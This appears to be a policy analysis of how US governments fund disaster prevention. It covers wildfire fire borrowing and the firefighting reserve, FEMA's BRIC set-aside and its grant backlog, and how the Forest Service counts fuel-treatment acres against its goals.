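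A state's wealth can count against its poorer towns when it asks for federal disaster aid. Floods in Arizona in September 2025 killed three people, destroyed 64 homes and damaged 312. *Arizona deserves to know why FEMA denied Globe*, an opinion article in the Arizona Daily Star, reports that the state raised its estimate of damage to public infrastructure from $33.5 million to about $96 million, but FEMA still rejected its request because it judged that the state could cope. The mayor of Miami, one of the flooded towns, said that local resources covered only 30% to 40% of what it needed for flood mitigation. The writer found no published method for judging what a state can afford. *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (Brown, 2026) reports that states were still unsure in September how much federal support they could count on. This uncertainty might encourage some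 states to prepare, but it also makes it harder to decide how much money to set aside.

This objection is strong where a town cannot afford prevention. A town that cannot raise $4 million will go without the levee whether it expects to bear 25% of the damage or all of it, so a larger share only adds to its losses. Federal money for the levee would help such a town and also correct its incentives. But the council's report does not cover the future of federal funding for mitigation before disasters, and FEMA had moved to cancel its main resilience grant programme in April 2025.

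## Budget rules that tie prevention to response

Legislatures usually set the prevention budget a year at a time but add to the response budget whenever a disaster requires it. In June 2026, for example, Idaho's wildfire-fighting fund ran out, but the state's crews kept working. The Spokesman-Review's *Idaho Gov. Little says state is preparing for challenging wildfire season* (2026) explains that the state pays with deficiency warrants, which the legislature pays off later. The warrants cover firefighting, so a forester who runs out of money for thinning trees has to wait for the next budget.

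Governments must still fund the response. Oregon approved $123 million for that summer's fires and arranged to borrow $150 million more. One legislator quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon lawmakers approve more than $120 million* (2026) complained that the approved money was coming from schools and health care. But the state approved it after the fires, when refusing was no longer realistic.

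Federal rules make a similar distinction. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress capped most annual spending for 2024 and 2025 but exempted a fixed sum for fighting wildfires, disaster relief up to a ceiling based largely on past relief, and anything that Congress and the president both designated an emergency. Emergency money has no ceiling and can pay for prevention. But Hoover (2020), in *Federal Wildfire Management*, reports that Congress appropriated extra wildfire money in seven of the ten years from 2011 to 2020, generally to fight fires or to repay money already spent fighting them.

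Under such a cap, money for forest thinning has to come from another capped programme, such as research or trail repair, but money for emergency firefighting does not. Prevention therefore looks more expensive to a budget official even when both cost taxpayers the same. Open-ended funding for firefighting is reasonable, because crews should not have to stop work mid-season when the money runs out. The effect on prevention depends on where the extra money comes from.

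### Fire borrowing

Until 2020, the US Forest Service and the Interior Department based their requests for firefighting money on average costs over ten years. Because agencies prepare budgets early, the ten years ended two years before the budget year. The 2018 request, for example, used costs from 2007 to 2016. If costs rise by 5% a year, the average is about 26% too low even for an ordinary season. GAO's *Wildfire Suppression* (2004) found that the agencies' estimates for 1999 to 2003 fell short of actual costs by about $1.8 billion.

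When the firefighting money ran out, the agencies could transfer funds from their other programmes, a practice known as fire borrowing. Congress usually repaid at least part of the money. Between 1999 and 2003, the agencies transferred more than $2.7 billion, and Congress repaid about 80% of it.

Even full repayment did not undo the damage. The agencies preferred to take money from projects that would not need all of it until later years, such as construction and other slow work. They delayed or cancelled contracts to clear vegetation, grants for communities to do the same, and even purchases of firefighting equipment. In one Arizona forest, a delay added $195,000 to the price of a piece of land. By the time Congress repaid the Forest Service, the agency sometimes had other priorities, so the money did not always return to the projects that had lost it. GAO found that neither agency consistently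 tracked these effects nationally, so nobody knows how much prevention was lost.

Firefighting also took a growing share of the Forest Service's regular budget. As the ten-year average cost rose, the agency had to request more for firefighting and had less for everything else. The agency reported in *The Rising Cost of Fire Operations* that fire's share of its budget grew from 16% in 1995 to 52% in 2015. That year, the firefighting budget grew by $115 million and other programmes lost the same amount. Fire staff had more than doubled since 1998, to over 12,000, while the staff who manage the national forests had fallen from about 18,000 to under 11,000.

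The Forest Service published these figures to persuade Congress to change the system. The 52% includes some prevention, because the fire account also paid for hazardous fuel treatment at the time. By Hoover's figures, that treatment made up about 14% of the agency's fire money in 2015. Without it, fire's share would have been about 45%.

Funding for fuel treatment fell after 2011 but had recovered by 2019. In 2020 prices, the two agencies together received $623 million for it in 2011, $494 million in 2013 and $670 million in 2019. Related programmes at the Forest Service lost more. Between 2001 and 2015, funding for managing vegetation and watersheds fell by 24% after inflation, and funding for land management planning fell by 64%. The agency warned that outdated forest plans lead to more appeals and lawsuits, which delay restoration work.

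### A separate reserve for firefighting

Congress first tried to stop fire borrowing with a reserve called FLAME, which it funded from 2010. FLAME added little money because, in many years, Congress split the ten-year average, putting about 70% into the ordinary firefighting accounts and 30% into the reserve. In 2011, it also cancelled $200 million of the $290 million it had given the Forest Service's reserve. The agency borrowed from other programmes in 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2017, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Wildfire Suppression Operations Reserve Fund* (2026), and took $720 million from non-fire programmes in 2018.

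A law passed in 2018 fixed the baseline for firefighting in the regular budget, starting in 2020, at $1.395 billion a year for the two agencies together, the ten-year average reported for 2015. It also let Congress add money to a new reserve without counting it against spending limits, up to a maximum that began at $2.25 billion in 2020 and rises by $100 million each year. The agencies can use the reserve only for emergency firefighting, once their regular firefighting money has run out, and unspent money carries over. Congress has provided the maximum every year. In 2026, the baseline and reserve together came to about $4.24 billion.

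Freezing the baseline protected other programmes from the rising average. By 2021, the Interior Department's ten-year average had reached $430 million, but its baseline stayed at $384 million. The difference of $46 million was nearly a quarter of what the department had received for fuel treatment the year before. The Forest Service probably gained much more, since its baseline was $1.01 billion and it had projected in 2015 that its average would reach nearly $1.8 billion by 2025.

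Heller (2026), in *Forest Service nears a return to 'fire borrowing' unless Congress acts*, credits the deal with keeping the agency from taking money from its other accounts. Taxpayers for Common Sense thinks it is too early to call the problem solved, because the Forest Service can still transfer money and the agencies have not reported consistently on how they use the reserve. The reserve appears to have been large enough for a typical year. The U.S. Forest Service's *Economic risks* puts the two agencies' firefighting costs at an average of $2.9 billion a year over a decade.

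The evidence that the 2018 law increased regular spending on prevention is weaker. The Interior Department's regular budget for fuel treatment rose from $194 million in 2020 to $214.5 million in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for Wildfire Management* (2025) and Hoover's earlier figures. That 11% increase was less than inflation. The Forest Service's budget for fuel treatment fell from $445 million to $175.5 million, but part of the drop occurred because the agency began listing salaries separately in 2021. The law reduced the amount of the regular budget used for firefighting but did not require Congress to spend the difference on prevention. If thinning makes fire seasons cheaper, the unspent reserve stays available for firefighting and cannot pay for more thinning.

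The arrangement expires when the 2027 fiscal year ends in September 2027. In January 2026, Congress had not agreed to extend it. In November, the Federation of American Scientists' *Want Better Wildfire Management?* still urged Congress to continue the reserve and base firefighting budgets on realistic costs.

If Congress let the reserve lapse and kept the same baseline, regular appropriations would cover less than half the cost of an average season. The shortfall of about $1.5 billion would be more than twice what the two agencies' fuel treatment programmes received in 2024. Unspent money in the reserve could delay the shortfall. Congress could also pass supplemental appropriations as it did before, but those often arrived after the agencies had already taken money from other work.

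### Prevention as a share of disaster aid

Fire borrowing left less money for prevention in years of heavy disaster spending, but another 2018 law, the Disaster Recovery Reform Act, provides more. The act lets the president set aside money for prevention after each major disaster declaration. The set-aside comes from FEMA's Disaster Relief Fund and can equal 6% of the aid that the agency expects to provide under seven sections of disaster law. Since 2020, FEMA has offered this money to states, territories and tribes through a competitive programme called Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC).

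The set-aside can be $600 million in a quiet year with $10 billion of relevant aid, and $4.8 billion if a catastrophe raises that aid to $80 billion. Covid-19 increased the set-aside in this way, because the president declared a major disaster in every state and the aid was enormous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026), FEMA offered $500 million in grants for 2020, $1 billion for 2021, almost $2.3 billion for 2022 and $1 billion for 2023. These are the amounts FEMA chose to offer, not each year's set-aside, and from 2022 they could include $200 million a year from the infrastructure law.

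Pandemic aid therefore increased the funding for flood defences. This helped towns with good projects, but the cost of the last disaster is a poor guide to how much a country should spend on preventing the next one. An eightfold rise in aid does not mean that eight times as many levees are worth building. It may also be a bad time to build them, since local officials and builders are busy with repairs. In quiet years the money shrinks, although a 1-in-100-year flood is just as likely. If prevention halved disaster aid, it would also halve its own funding. And because the fund depends on aid for disasters that have occurred, a catastrophe that has never happened adds nothing to it.

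The rule does have a political advantage. After a disaster, voters pay more attention to prevention and Congress is more willing to provide money. A fixed percentage gives prevention a share of that money without a separate vote on each project, and FEMA can save some of that share for years with fewer disasters. By early 2026, about $5.1 billion was set aside for BRIC, although FEMA had already selected projects that would use much of it.

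Governments may also be tempted to divert money from a large balance. When FEMA moved to cancel BRIC in April 2025, it announced that undistributed money would go back to the Disaster Relief Fund or the Treasury. In May, it told Congress that it had made money set aside for BRIC available within the relief fund. After 20 states sued, the government denied having ended the programme or used its money for anything else. In August, a judge barred the government from spending the money on other purposes, and in December he ruled that the termination was unlawful. FEMA reopened applications in March 2026, with $1 billion to cover two fiscal years, according to CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order* (2026).

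FEMA's post-disaster mitigation grants follow disaster spending even more directly. A governor generally requests them along with other aid, and the maximum is a percentage, set on a sliding scale, of the federal assistance expected for that disaster. For storm disasters that the president declared in February and March 2025, the limit was $65.5 million for Kentucky, $15.7 million for West Virginia and $0.6 million for Oklahoma. States can usually spend the grants anywhere in the state and on any type of hazard, so a grant awarded after a flood can fund earthquake protection. But a state without a disaster gets nothing from this programme, however high its risk.

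These grants have historically been FEMA's largest source of mitigation money, but the president has to approve them. Congressional Research Service's *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025* (2026) found that the president approved none for new major disasters between 18 March 2025 and mid-January 2026. CBS News reported that by late March, a year had passed without an approval. Formulas set the size of both the set-aside and the grants, but neither formula requires the president to provide any money.

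### One-off and protected funds

Congress can also fund prevention without waiting for a disaster. The 2021 infrastructure law gave FEMA $3.5 billion to reduce flood damage to insurable buildings, $1 billion for BRIC and $500 million for state loan funds, spread over 2022 to 2026. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *U.S. Forest Service Wildfire Spending Accounts* (2026) counts another $3.2 billion from that law for the Forest Service's wildfire work, plus $1.8 billion from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022.

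An agency that knows its funding five years ahead can plan multiyear work. But temporary money can replace regular money instead of adding to it. Breakthrough Journal's *U.S. Wildfire Mitigation Funding Hit New Highs in 2024, Now What?* argues that this happened to some extent with fuel treatment, where Congress reduced regular funding as the new money arrived. The replacement is hard to measure because the Forest Service changed how it lists salaries. The Interior Department's regular fuel budget, by contrast, rose over the same period. Total funding for fuel treatment reached record highs, but acres treated did not keep pace.

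The larger problem is that the infrastructure law's money is temporary. In 2024, the law provided $259 million for the two agencies' main fuel treatment budgets, on top of $390 million in regular funding. Its last annual instalment was for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Unless Congress replaces this money, these budgets will lose about 40% of their funding, apart from any unspent balances. Crews hired with the five-year money may have to leave just as they become experienced. If the firefighting reserve also lapses, fiscal 2028 will be the first year without either the reserve or a new instalment from the law.

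A bigger fund would only postpone this problem. A bill described by the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley would create a $30 billion fund for reducing wildfire risk, about 46 times what the two fuel treatment budgets received in 2024. How long the fund lasted would depend on how fast the agencies spent it, and a later government could take back what remained. When FEMA moved to cancel BRIC, it planned to return about $882 million from the infrastructure law to the Treasury or let Congress reassign it.

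Australia's Disaster Ready Fund offers steadier funding, with up to A$200 million a year for five years drawn from government investments. A year with few disasters does not reduce this limit, and recovery costs do not automatically count against it. But the fund is small compared with the country's recovery costs, and the limit does not rise with prices. With inflation of 3% a year, A$200 million would buy about 11% less in the fifth year than in the first.

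### Stability, size and exposure to raids

| Arrangement | Stability | Size | Exposure to being raided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual fuel treatment budget with fire borrowing | Fairly steady appropriations, but sudden losses in bad fire years | $494–670 million a year in 2011–2020, in 2020 prices | High |
| Annual fuel treatment budget with a firefighting reserve | Fairly steady until the reserve expires | $390 million of regular money in 2024, with Forest Service salaries listed separately | Lower while the reserve is large enough |
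| 6% set-aside | Peaks after large disasters | $0.5–2.3 billion a year offered for 2020–2023, including some infrastructure-law money | High when a large balance builds up |
| Post-disaster grants | Depends on each disaster and on the president's approval | Historically FEMA's largest source of mitigation money | The president can withhold approval |
| 2021 infrastructure law | Five years of money, then nothing | $5 billion for FEMA mitigation programmes | FEMA tried to give up part of it |
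| Disaster Ready Fund | Steady for five years | A$200 million a year | Separate from recovery, but parliament can change it |

A combination of these rules could work better than any one alone. Suppose a government puts 6% of disaster aid into a protected fund and limits withdrawals to $1 billion a year. If one catastrophe adds $5 billion and each later year adds $600 million, the fund could pay the full $1 billion for more than 12 years, even without earning interest. The government would need regular funding to start it before the first catastrophe, and a strong rule against diverting the balance. For BRIC, a ban on diverting the money was not enough to restart grants. The judge imposed it in August 2025, but FEMA did not open a new round of applications until the following March, after further court orders.

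## Wildfire fuel treatment in the United States: acres promised and acres treated

Wildfire prevention allows an unusually direct comparison of promised and completed work because the US Forest Service sets its targets in acres and publishes the number it treats each year. The agency, part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), manages more than 193 million acres. According to the USDA Office of Inspector General, more than 66.9 million of those acres face a high or very high hazard from fires that would be difficult to contain.

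In 2022, the Forest Service adopted a ten-year strategy to treat up to 20 million acres of its own land, on top of the work it would have done anyway, and 30 million acres of other federal, state, tribal and private land. The agency also sets a goal for each fiscal year (October to September), which was 3.6 million acres in both 2025 and 2026.

### The official count

The official figures on acres treated come from the Forest Service and Department of the Interior's *Summary of Federal Wildland Fire Fuels Management Accomplishments*, which covers 2003 to 2025. The Forest Service's total rose from less than 2 million acres in 2003 to 3.6 million in 2009, when temporary stimulus money paid for some of the work, then fell to 2.6 million by 2012. It reached a record 3.9 million in 2023, after the infrastructure law added money, and then fell again.

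| Fiscal year | Planned burns | Thinning and other work | Wildfires counted as treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 2012–2021 | 1.31 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 2.71 |
| 2022 | 1.67 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 2.92 |
| 2023 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 0.62 | 3.89 |
| 2024 | 2.19 | 1.13 | 0.36 | 3.68 |
| 2025 | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 3.01 |

*Forest Service acres in millions, from the official series. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.*

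The agency would need to average about 4.7 million acres a year, 2 million more than before, to treat 20 million additional acres in ten years. It has never come close to that rate. From 2022 to 2025 it treated 13.5 million acres, about 2.6 million more than it would have at its average rate for the previous decade. That increase is 13% of the full target and a third of what a steady pace would have produced by then. If the baseline is the 2018 to 2021 average, the increase is only a quarter of that amount. The series leaves out most state and private land, so it doesn't measure progress towards the other 30 million acres.

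Meeting the annual goals would not have achieved the strategy's target either. Treating 3.6 million acres a year would add about 9 million acres over a decade, less than half of the 20 million. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, complained that the Trump administration had reduced its goals and seemed content to treat 2% of the agency's land each year (Wyden's office, *Wyden Sounds Alarm on Trump Administration's Hazardous Fuels Backlog*).

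### Two accounts of 2025

In his *Statement of Tom Schultz* (2026) to a House subcommittee in July, the Forest Service's chief said the agency treated about 3.3 million acres in fiscal 2025, or 92% of its goal. The Center for Western Priorities, a public lands advocacy group, counted about 2.6 million acres in calendar 2025, down from 4.1 million in 2024, which is the drop reported in Montana Public Radio's *Forest Service fuel treatments dropped by 35% in 2025* (2026). Sommer's *Trump administration falls behind on wildfire prevention with risky fire season ahead* (2026) reports almost the same totals from an analysis by Grassroots Wildland Firefighters, which campaigns for federal firefighters, and a mapping consultancy. Both analyses used the agency's own tracking data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

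Part of the difference arises because the figures cover different months. Fiscal 2025 ran from October 2024, almost four months before President Trump took office, to September 2025. It therefore includes the autumn burning season of 2024, while calendar 2025 includes the following autumn, when a government shutdown interrupted work. Grassroots Wildland Firefighters' *Memo on Declines in Wildfire Preparedness* (2025) reports less than 1.7 million acres treated from January to September 2025, 38% below the average for the same months of the previous four years. If that count and the official one cover the same kinds of work, about 1.3 million of the 3 million acres in the official total for fiscal 2025 were treated in the last three months of 2024.

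Counting wildfires makes an even larger difference. The agency has some reason to count mild ones, which can clear undergrowth much as planned burns do, but they are weak evidence of whether it kept its promise because nobody planned or carried out the work. The wildfire acres in the official series more than doubled in 2025. The Forest Service's total fell by 18% from 2024 with those acres included, but by 36% without them, from 3.32 million acres to 2.14 million, which is very close to the advocates' figure even though the years differ. Deliberate work came to 59% of the 3.6 million acre goal.

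The agency's progress reports fit this reading. *Shrinking Forest Service falls behind on wildfire prevention* (Heller, 2025) describes a letter in which Schultz put the total at about 2.2 million acres in mid-September, two weeks before the fiscal year ended. That is almost exactly the final figure excluding wildfire acres. The agency may have added those acres at the end, although late reports of thinning and burning could also have raised the total.

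Schultz's testimony also implies that about a million acres of national forest burned in fiscal 2025, roughly half the ten-year average. If the 870,000 wildfire acres in the series are part of that million, the agency counted most of the burned land as treated.

Even when wildfires are counted, the Forest Service's line in the official table adds up to 3.0 million acres, not 3.3 million. The combined total for the two agencies is 295,002 acres larger than the sum of their separate lines, and adding those acres to the Forest Service's line gives 3.3 million. The extra acres may be grant-funded work on other land, since the Forest Service began including data from a grants portal that year. If so, the 3.3 million is not comparable with the 3.7 million for 2024, which left out work by states.

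The figures for every year may also count the same land more than once. If a crew thins 100 acres and burns the same ground the next spring, the job may appear as 200 acres. The agencies do not explain in the notes to the series how they handle such cases. Repeat treatment can be good practice, because thinning leaves debris to burn and brush grows back. But it means that the 65 million acres the Forest Service has reported since 2003 can't be taken as evidence that it has treated a third of its land.

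Schultz told a House hearing in June 2026 that the 2025 result was in line with the five-year average, according to Legis1, a congressional news service. The total was in line with the 2020 to 2024 average of 3.2 million acres, but the acreage excluding wildfires was 22% below average. He reported nearly 2.5 million acres by late July for fiscal 2026 and expected to meet the goal.

### Why the agency fell short

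The Forest Service told Sommer that fuel treatment fell in 2025 mostly because its staff were busy fighting fires and because conditions in the Southeast, including heavy fuel left by Hurricane Helene, were wrong for planned burning. In his letter, Schultz cited "operational challenges", wildfires at home, and help the agency had sent to Canada.

Firefighting takes people away from prevention because many of the same crews do both jobs. This is why Bobbie Scopa, vice president of Grassroots Wildland Firefighters, wants separate staff for fuel treatment. National forests had more fire starts in fiscal 2025 than in any year since 2016, which supports the agency's account. In 2016, however, the agency's deliberate fuel treatment rose by 14%. One earlier year is weak evidence, but it suggests that prevention doesn't have to collapse when there are many fires.

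Weather also explains part of the fall. Crews do most planned burns in short cool, wet periods in spring and autumn, and missing one can delay a burn by half a year. Planned burning accounted for 86% of the fall in deliberate work. Southern states have had twice as much planned burning as western states over the past four years, so a bad season there has a large effect on the national total. National Forest Advocates, citing the Center for Western Priorities, reports that treatment fell by 68% in Florida, Georgia and South Carolina. But it also fell in four western states where Helene did no damage: Montana (63%), Oregon (47%), Idaho (45%) and California (40%).

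Staff cuts are the most plausible explanation for much of the rest. The Forest Service lost 5,860 people, 16% of its workforce, in the first half of 2025. That summer it treated only 57% as many acres as in an average summer of the previous four years. CBS News' *Firefighters struggle with staffing, equipment shortages amid record wildfire season* reports that the cuts removed administrative employees who did tasks such as authorising equipment and land use, though they did not directly target frontline firefighters. Scopa gives the example of a contracting officer, without whom the agency cannot hire a company to do the thinning.

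In a March 2026 survey of 825 federal wildland fire employees, 57.6% said their unit had cancelled or postponed planned burns because it had too few people. Grassroots Wildland Firefighters ran the survey with a federal employees' union, and both had an interest in the results. Unhappy employees may also have been more likely to respond. Even so, the survey directly links staff shortages to cancelled or delayed burns, which the national totals cannot do.

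A lack of money explains much less of the decline in treatment. Spending commitments from the regular fuel treatment account fell 8% in fiscal 2025, to $163 million, according to USDA's budget notes for 2027, while deliberate treatment fell 36%. The unspent balance in that account nearly doubled, from $15.3 million to $29.7 million.

Older obstacles also help explain why the agency never reached the pace its strategy required. In 2020, Matthew Hurteau, an ecologist at the University of New Mexico, and his colleagues began planning a burn in California's Teakettle Experimental Forest, which had not had a major wildfire since 1865. The project obtained more than $5 million from the state fire agency, but the Forest Service had to complete environmental reviews before the burn could start. The reviews were still unfinished in August 2025, when a lightning fire burned the whole 3,200-acre forest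 in a day and killed many of its old pines. Hurteau blames local managers for lacking the will to move the burn forward, so environmental law was not the only cause of the delay.

Breakthrough Journal attributes some of the national shortfall to multiyear reviews and to lawsuits, which challenge forest projects more often than any other kind of federal project. Large treatments need years of planning anyway, so some of the infrastructure law's money may still produce results. Slow reviews are a poor explanation for the sudden fall in 2025, because the agriculture secretary made emergency powers available on more than 112 million acres that April to speed up the work.

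Escaped burns also make officials cautious. After planned burns escaped in New Mexico in 2022, the Forest Service paused planned burning nationwide. The agency reports that fewer than 1% of its burns escape, but an official who approves one that does may have to answer for destroyed homes, and is much less likely to be blamed for a wildfire years after postponing a burn. The pause barely affected the annual total, since the agency burned 1.67 million acres in fiscal 2022 and 1.69 million the year before. Any lasting effect would come from burns that managers never proposed, which acreage counts don't include.

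GAO's *Forest Service* (2024), a review that followed the New Mexico escapes, also found that the agency had no strategic workforce plan for planned burning. The agency had formed a committee to deal with staffing but could not say when it would finish a plan. It therefore did not know how many trained people the programme needed when the job losses of 2025 hit.

### Spending the agency could not trace

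In September 2024, the inspector general questioned $205.6 million, all the fuel treatment money that the Forest Service had received for 2022 and 2023 from one section of the infrastructure law. "Questioned" does not mean stolen or wasted. The Forest Service had put this money under a budget code that also covered other parts of the law, so it could only estimate how much it had spent on fuel treatment. It tried twice to list the projects and their funding, but both lists added up to more than Congress had provided, partly because some projects appeared several times.

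An agency that cannot connect money to projects cannot calculate what it costs to treat an acre, or show whether more money paid for more work. The Forest Service agreed to track the money separately and said it had changed its accounts for 2024. The inspector general closed the case that October. But a later inspection, *IIJA – Firefighting Workforce Training* (2026), found that the agency had again mixed infrastructure money with other funds, in a $50 million programme that included workforce training. Inspectors questioned $4.6 million and found no clear goals for the training money.

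Congress gave the Interior Department $878 million over five years for fuel treatment. *Audit faults Interior handling of wildland fire funds* (Doyle, 2025) reports that the department's auditors found agencies had mishandled, and in some cases misspent, supplemental money meant to reduce fire risk.

### Why the timber target was easier to meet

The Forest Service also has an annual target for selling timber. GAO's *Forest Service* (2026) found that the agency missed this target by an average of 10% from 2014 to 2024 and met it in 2025, the year its workforce shrank by about 20%. Officials had blamed the earlier misses on staffing and legal challenges, which also slow fuel treatment.

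By USDA's figures, timber sales rose just over 1%, from 2.9 billion board feet in 2024 to 2.94 billion in 2025. (A board foot is a piece of wood one foot square and an inch thick.) That rise is too small to have closed a 10% gap, so either the agency was already close to its target in 2024 or the target changed. Timber sales usually reach about 90% of their target, which is no better than the 92% that the Forest Service reports for fuel treatment in 2025. Timber looks much more successful only if wildfires are excluded from the fuel treatment figure, which lowers it to 59%.

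Timber sales are easier to deliver than fuel treatment because a sale counts when the buyer signs a contract. Fuel treatment generally counts after the work is done, not when the Forest Service hires a contractor. By August 2025, companies held contracts for 8.3 billion board feet of timber that they had not yet cut, up 15% in a year. Buyers also pay for the timber and supply the loggers, and a sale does not have to wait for cool, damp weather.

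Timber sales also benefited from political priority. A presidential order in March 2025 called for more timber, and USDA credits both the agency's focus on timber output and a slight fall in the number of sales that attracted no bids. Congress then wrote higher timber targets into law, according to *The State of Our Nation's Federal Forests* (Butler, Miller and Devereaux, 2026), a memo by Republican congressional staff. The administration asked to raise the timber budget from $39 million to $175 million. It also requested a large increase for fuel treatment, but as part of a new fire agency that Congress had not agreed to create.

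The agency evidently could protect timber sales, a priority, while losing staff. This weakens the argument that the cuts made a decline in all forest work unavoidable, although nobody has shown that the agency moved people from burning to timber sales. Selling more timber is also a poor substitute for fuel treatment, because sawmills use large trunks, while much of the fire hazard is brush and small trees. USDA reports that falling prices for pulpwood and other low-value wood made this smaller material harder to remove in 2025.

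### Whether acres measure protection

Treatment can make a later fire much less severe. Breakthrough Journal's *Trump's Reorganization Adds to Perfect Storm of Wildfire Risk* (2026) describes a 2024 meta-analysis of studies of western US forests, which found that wildfires were 62–72% less severe in treated areas than in untreated ones, and that thinning followed by burning worked best. A 2025 study of planned burning alone found that it reduced severity by an average of only 16% during California's 2020 fire season, and net smoke by 14%. The 16% figure may be closer to the effect of treating a typical acre in the official count, because planned burns make up more than half of the agency's deliberate work.

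Studies of damage and cost are also favourable. Butler and her co-authors cite research on nearly 300 western wildfires that found thinning and planned burns had prevented $2.8 billion in losses. They also cite another 2026 study, in which Strabo and Reimer estimate that each dollar spent on treatment saves five or six dollars in firefighting costs. In their memo, Butler and her co-authors argue for a bill to speed up treatment, so they have reason to select favourable results.

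The estimate of firefighting savings is difficult to apply to the whole programme. In 2024, the two agencies' main fuel treatment budgets came to about $650 million. At five dollars saved per dollar spent, that would avoid more than $3.2 billion in firefighting costs, which is more than the $2.9 billion a year the agencies spend on firefighting on average. For the ratio to hold, firefighting without treatment would have to cost more than twice as much as it does now. The ratio is easier to believe for treatments where expensive fires are likely, such as in forests near homes, because the government spends heavily to defend homes.

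A treated acre reduces fire damage only if a fire reaches it before the vegetation grows back. Suppose a treatment lasts ten years. If the chance of a fire arriving is 1% each year, the chance that the treatment is useful is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If the yearly chance is 3%, it is about 26%. Treating an acre at the higher risk is therefore worth more than two and a half times as much, even before counting any homes nearby, but either acre adds the same amount to the total acreage treated.

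Acreage goals encourage managers to treat the cheapest land. For illustration, a manager with $1 million could burn 5,000 remote acres at $200 each or thin 500 acres beside a town at $2,000 each. The remote burn would count ten times as much toward the goal, regardless of how much the town could lose in a fire.

There is limited evidence that the Forest Service chooses land that is easy to treat over land at higher risk. For the first round of its strategy, it chose 10 of 29 proposed landscapes. The inspector general found that high-risk areas made up only 17% of one chosen landscape, while the agency had rejected others where they made up 52% to 100%. Its criteria also included cost and how ready a project was to start, which are sensible but favour places where acres can be treated quickly. The agency had not recorded its reasons, so the inspector general could not tell whether the choice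 was justified. However, 67% of the acres it treated in fiscal 2024 were in areas where homes meet wild vegetation, so it was not simply burning remote land to raise its total.

How serious the 2025 decline was also depends on where it occurred. *Wildfire concerns and forest treatment topics of USFS hearing* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Schultz argued at the June hearing that most of the decline was in the South, not in the western states with the greatest danger. If he is right, the country lost less protection than the national acreage suggests, but treatment also fell sharply in Montana, Oregon, Idaho and California. To settle the question, the agency would need to estimate how much each treatment reduced the expected damage. GAO found in 2024 that the agency had struggled for years to develop such measures, and GAO still lists its recommendation to adopt them as open.

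## FEMA's resilience grants: from appropriation to finished project

Unlike the Forest Service, which can send its own crews to treat the land it manages, FEMA pays other governments to do preventive work, so its results also depend on state grant offices and town engineers. Under Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), the programme funded mainly by the 6% set-aside, states, territories and tribes can pass their grants on to towns, counties and school districts as subgrants.

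Applicants asked for $15.7 billion for 2020 to 2023, more than three times the $4.8 billion available. According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA selected projects worth $4.622 billion from those years, but by 29 March 2026 it had obligated only $1.0 billion (21.6%). The obligated share ranged from 51.4% for 2020 to 3.9% for 2023.

| Fiscal year | Selected | Obligated | Share of money obligated | Share of applications with any money obligated |
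|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $487 million | $251 million | 51% | 93% |
| 2021 | $987 million | $364 million | 37% | 93% |
| 2022 | $2.2 billion | $359 million | 16% | 76% |
| 2023 | $991 million | $39 million | 4% | 26% |
| All four years | $4.6 billion | $1.0 billion | 22% | 64% |

*Calculated from Congressional Research Service figures for 29 March 2026.*

Much of the decline from year to year occurs because newer projects have had less time to reach an agreement. But that doesn't explain why FEMA had yet to commit nearly half the money for fiscal year 2020 more than five years after that year ended.

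### Why the totals differ

Federal judge Richard Stearns describes how FEMA awards the grants in *Memorandum and Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), his ruling in a lawsuit over the programme. FEMA first selects applications for closer review. The applicants then negotiate with the agency and obtain permits, which can take months or years. FEMA obligates money only when the parties sign a final agreement. Some projects have separate design and construction phases, and a town that has finished the design needs FEMA's approval again before it can build.

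According to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026), a September 2026 GAO audit of the programme found that FEMA had awarded 1,245 subgrants worth about $2.5 billion by March 2025. A year later, the Congressional Research Service counted almost the same number of applications with obligations, 1,242, but those obligations totalled only $1.0 billion.

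The two totals most likely differ because GAO counted the full value of each project with an award, while the Congressional Research Service counted only the money FEMA had legally committed so far. A $10 million floodwall with a signed agreement for $1 million of design work would add $10 million to GAO's total and $1 million to the Congressional Research Service's. GAO also found about 700 applications, worth roughly $2.2 billion, still waiting for a decision. Adding the awarded subgrants brings the total to about 1,945 applications and $4.7 billion, close to everything FEMA had selected.

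Cancelled grants probably don't explain the gap. GAO's *DHS Grants* reports that FEMA terminated 215 grants in fiscal 2025 and withdrew $999 million obligated to them. But Stearns found in December 2025 that the agency had not formally terminated any BRIC grant it had already awarded.

By March 2025, FEMA had reimbursed only $62 million, or 1.3% of the money selected, and closed 37 subgrants, or 3% of those awarded and about 2% of all selected applications. These figures probably understate the work done, because towns spend money before FEMA reimburses them and a finished project can stay open until the final paperwork is complete. But BRIC has also paid for studies and plans, so some of the 37 closed subgrants may not have funded any construction.

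### Delays before the cancellation

FEMA paid out that $62 million and closed those 37 subgrants before it cancelled the programme in April 2025. The 700 applications must also have been waiting by then, because FEMA selected no new projects and awarded no subgrants between April 2025 and March 2026. The backlog had built up under the agency's normal procedures, and the cancellation stopped FEMA from reducing it.

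GAO found that FEMA took a median of seven to nine months to review an application and award the money. If that median covers only completed reviews, it leaves out the applications that have waited longest. State and local officials were already describing the process of applying for FEMA's mitigation grants as complex and lengthy before BRIC's backlog, according to GAO's *Disaster Resilience* (2021). *Disaster Resilience* also reports that FEMA intended to review the process but had no documented plan to do so.

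Small applicants have few staff to handle this process. The Cuba City school district in rural Wisconsin, which has 670 students, first applied for a tornado shelter in late 2020. Lieberman (2026), in *A School Wants a Tornado Shelter*, reports that FEMA rejected the application, although the district's grants consultant believed the agency had misapplied its criteria. FEMA selected the project in August 2022. The superintendent and his staff then worked on the paperwork until the cancellation, which they learned about from news reports. In May 2026 they still had no money, five and a half years after first applying, and more than four of those years had passed before FEMA cancelled anything.

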